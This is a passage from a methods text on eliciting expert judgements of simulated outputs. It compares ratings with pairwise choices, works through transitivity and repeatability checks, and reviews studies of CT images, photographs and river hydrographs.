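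Mantiuk and colleagues still found an advantage for choices. The effect size, which is the difference between two images' scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was significantly larger for choices than for ratings. They also calculated how many measurements an experimenter would need for an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference between two compression levels. Between "small" and "medium" on their size scale, the experimenter would need 38 measurements with ratings and 26 with choices. Between "medium" and "large", the experimenter would need 66 with ratings and 29 with choices.

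A measurement is one person's score for an image in one session. When people choose between two images, that score combines several comparisons. The scores from choices were also positions in a ranking, which can exaggerate the effect size. If two images differ by half a standard deviation and an observer only puts them in order, the effect size is about 0.57 instead of 0.5. This exaggeration could explain some of the advantage of choices, but probably not all of it. Differences between the two groups of people could also have contributed.

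Graded comparisons, which ask how much better one image is than the other, took longer than plain choices, and their effect size was not significantly different from that of any other method. Mantiuk and colleagues add that rating may work better when the images differ more, which fits the results for the two sets of CT scans.

### Counting circles

Neither the CT study nor the photograph study tested whether choices were transitive. Both used sorting algorithms, which assume transitivity and so produce a consistent ranking even if an observer's answers across all pairs would have been contradictory. Mantiuk and colleagues note that circular choices are quite common when people compare every pair, especially if the images are similar.

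To test transitivity, the analyst needs one expert's forced choices on every pair in a small set of outputs. Three outputs form a triangle, and the choices are circular if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In every triangle that isn't circular, exactly one output beats both of the others. An output with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triangles, so the number of circles among n outputs is

circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2

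Suppose an expert who believes that a coin is fair compares five outputs. All ten choices favour the output with the count nearer 50, except that the expert picks 59 heads over 49:

| Output | Heads | Wins | Triangles in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 44 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 59 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 66 | 0 | 0 |

Five outputs make ten triangles, and the last column adds up to 8, so the other two triangles are circles. One is A over B, B over D, and D over A. The other is A over C, C over D, and D over A.

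Two circles is close to what guessing would produce, since someone who guesses every answer makes 2.5 on average and none 12% of the time. A single slip caused both circles here, and an expert with a noise of 5 points would make that slip in 13% of showings. Reversing A and B instead would have caused no circles. Five outputs are therefore too few for a useful test. With eight outputs there are 56 triangles, and guessing gives 14 circles on average with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a count of seven or fewer would seldom come from guessing.

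Circles can also come from ordinary noise. If three outputs are spaced one σ apart, Thurstone's formula predicts a circle about 10% of the time, even though each output has one fixed score. To check whether a circle has another cause, the analyst can ask the same three questions two more times. If noise is the only cause, the chance that all six new answers match the original ones is at most 1 in 64, whatever the three scores are.

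A persistent circle suggests that the expert is using different criteria for different pairs. When judging election charts, an expert might compare the charts by the size of the largest party in one pair and by the number of small parties in another. Giving each chart a single realism score then can't describe the answers.

### River flows judged by 622 people

The largest study of choices between simulations is *In Defense of Metrics* (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023), from hydrology. Participants saw two simulated hydrographs of the same river, along with the flow that gauges had recorded. They could answer that one simulation matched better, or that both were equally good or equally bad. In total, 622 people judged 14,586 pairs from 13 models. Because they could see the recorded flow, they were judging how well the simulations matched it, not how realistic they were in general.

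In a follow-up, 32 people gave another 589 answers about a smaller set of pairs, so the researchers could compare several answers to the same question. Two people's answers to the same question matched 43% of the time. Random answers would have matched about 29% of the time, given how often participants chose each of the four options, so κ is roughly 0.2. A person's answer matched the majority of the others 51% of the time.

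Much of the disagreement involved ties. When one person answered "equally good", another person gave the same answer only 15% of the time, compared with about half the time for answers that favoured one simulation. Leaving out the tie options would have raised the share of matching answers, but random guesses would then have matched half the time.

Gauch and colleagues also looked for contradictions in 2,507 triangles of three models, after merging the two kinds of tie. They found 66% of the triangles consistent, compared with the 48% expected if all three answers were equally likely. The 48% baseline applies only when ties are allowed. In a forced choice, guessing makes 75% of triangles consistent, so 66% would be worse than guessing.

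The 66% does not show how transitive any one participant was. The researchers defined a triangle by its models, river, dates and task, and did not require all three answers to come from the same person. Suppose three experts have these orders of preference:

- **Expert 1:** A, B, C
- **Expert 2:** B, C, A
- **Expert 3:** C, A, B

If one expert prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, their combined choices form a circle even though none of them has contradicted themselves. The figure therefore mixes disagreement between experts with contradictions in a single expert's answers.

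Some of the triangles counted as inconsistent may also have been reasonable. Gauch and colleagues counted a triangle as inconsistent if A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. An expert who calls a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 3 points would give these answers if A, B and C scored 0, −2 and −4. The researchers describe their definition as a rough heuristic. Forced choices, which don't allow ties, avoid the problem.

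The overall ranking was clear despite the low agreement on single pairs. The best model, a neural network, won 86% of its decided comparisons, while the worst models won fewer than a third of theirs. Random disagreement largely cancels out over thousands of answers, but less so over 180 choices from one expert.

### Predicting the choices from error measures

Gauch and colleagues then tried to predict the answers from 14 standard measures of error, such as the correlation between simulated and recorded flow. A statistical model that used only these measures predicted 51% of the answers correctly. A neural network that used the flows themselves predicted 50%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 34% of the time.

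The researchers conclude that the measures already capture what people consistently look for in a hydrograph. This is plausible, though a neural network trained on more answers might have found something the measures leave out. The result matters when a recorded flow exists, because a computer can then do much of the expert's work, but in prior elicitation there is often no such record.

In an earlier study, *Assessing the adequacy of catchment streamflow yield estimates*, Chiew and McMahon (1993) asked hydrologists for absolute judgements, surveying them about how good a simulated flow had to be to be satisfactory. According to Gauch and colleagues, 63 experts sorted simulations into categories from perfect to unusable. The answers showed which values of the error measures went with good simulations, but were less helpful for identifying poor ones.

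Crochemore (2011), in *Evaluation of hydrological models*, used both formats with 150 hydrologists and 40 hydrographs. Each person picked the better of two simulations, or called them equivalent, and then rated the better one on a seven-point scale. For the typical pair of experts, ratings were more similar than choices (75% versus 57%), the opposite of the CT result.

However, the formula for similarity favours the longer scale, as Crochemore acknowledges. It depends on the distance between two answers as a share of the largest possible distance. Two people who answer at random would be about 42% similar on the three-option choice and 53% similar on the seven-point scale. If their ratings cluster around "average" with a standard deviation of 1.4 grades, similarity on the seven-point scale rises to 67%. Experts who had chosen different simulations also then rated different curves. The study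 therefore can't show which format produces more agreement.

### A checking routine

For an elicitation that uses both formats, the following checks fit into an ordinary session:

1. **Transitivity.** Choose eight outputs that range from convincing to doubtful, and include all 28 pairs among the expert's choices, scattered through the session. Keep the outputs the same, because a new run for each pair could create circles by luck. Count the circles from the wins, and repeat the questions in any circle that involves an obvious difference.
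2. **Repeatability.** Include 20 ratings and 20 choices as hidden repeats, spaced out as described earlier.
3. **Agreement.** If there are several experts, show them all the same eight outputs and 28 pairs, and have them rate the same 20 outputs. Report agreement for a single expert, with both versions of the ICC if the ratings use a scale.
4. **Accuracy.** Use the expert's answers from the pilot with the invented process. If there was no pilot, a few easy pairs can at least reveal carelessness.

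The 28 choices and the first showing of each repeated question also count as data for the belief distribution. The repeats add about 11 minutes at the speeds assumed earlier.

The analyst should compare the share of matching repeats with what the fitted model predicts for those questions, because no single pass mark suits every session. If an expert prefers one output in a proportion p of showings, two answers will match with probability

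p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.85, the expected match rate is about 75%, or 15 matches out of 20. With only 20 repeats, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so 13 matches would not be worrying, but 8 would.

To compare how repeatable the two formats are, the analyst can convert ratings into choices, as Shah and colleagues did, and check how often the same output wins in both sessions. The real choices and the converted ratings should cover the same pairs. The analyst also needs to count ties separately, because an expert who rates everything a 4 would otherwise have no reversals and look perfectly repeatable.

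### When the answers fail a check

The right response depends on which pairs the expert answers inconsistently. If an expert's repeated answers differ only for close pairs, the expert is probably paying attention but cannot see a difference. More answers will help, as will pairs of values that are further apart. Reversals on easy pairs suggest fatigue or a misunderstanding. The analyst should then stop for a break, explain the task again and repeat the affected block, rather than fit the model to careless answers as if they reflected uncertainty about θ.

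If an expert ranks the simulations in the same order throughout the session but gives them all lower grades later on, the expert has become stricter. The analyst can estimate a separate threshold for each block of ratings, or estimate the shape of the belief distribution using only the expert's choices between pairs.

If an expert's choices remain circular, collecting more answers to the same question won't fix the problem. The analyst should ask which features the expert was looking at, then either ask about each one separately or tell the expert which one matters for the decision.

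Experts who disagree with each other but give the same answers when asked again may simply hold different beliefs. Excluding the one furthest from the majority would make the group look more certain than it is. Mantiuk and colleagues describe a screening rule from television research that removes an observer only if more than 5% of their scores are far from the group's average and those scores fall above the average about as often as below it. The rule therefore keeps a strict judge, whose scores are consistently low, but removes someone who clicks at random. It needs a sizeable group, so with three or four experts it is better to talk to the one who stands out.

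If an expert's answers are repeatable and transitive but wrong in the pilot, collecting more answers would narrow the belief distribution around the wrong value. The analyst should instead give the expert another round of training on the invented process. If that doesn't help, the analyst should not use that expert's distribution as a prior.
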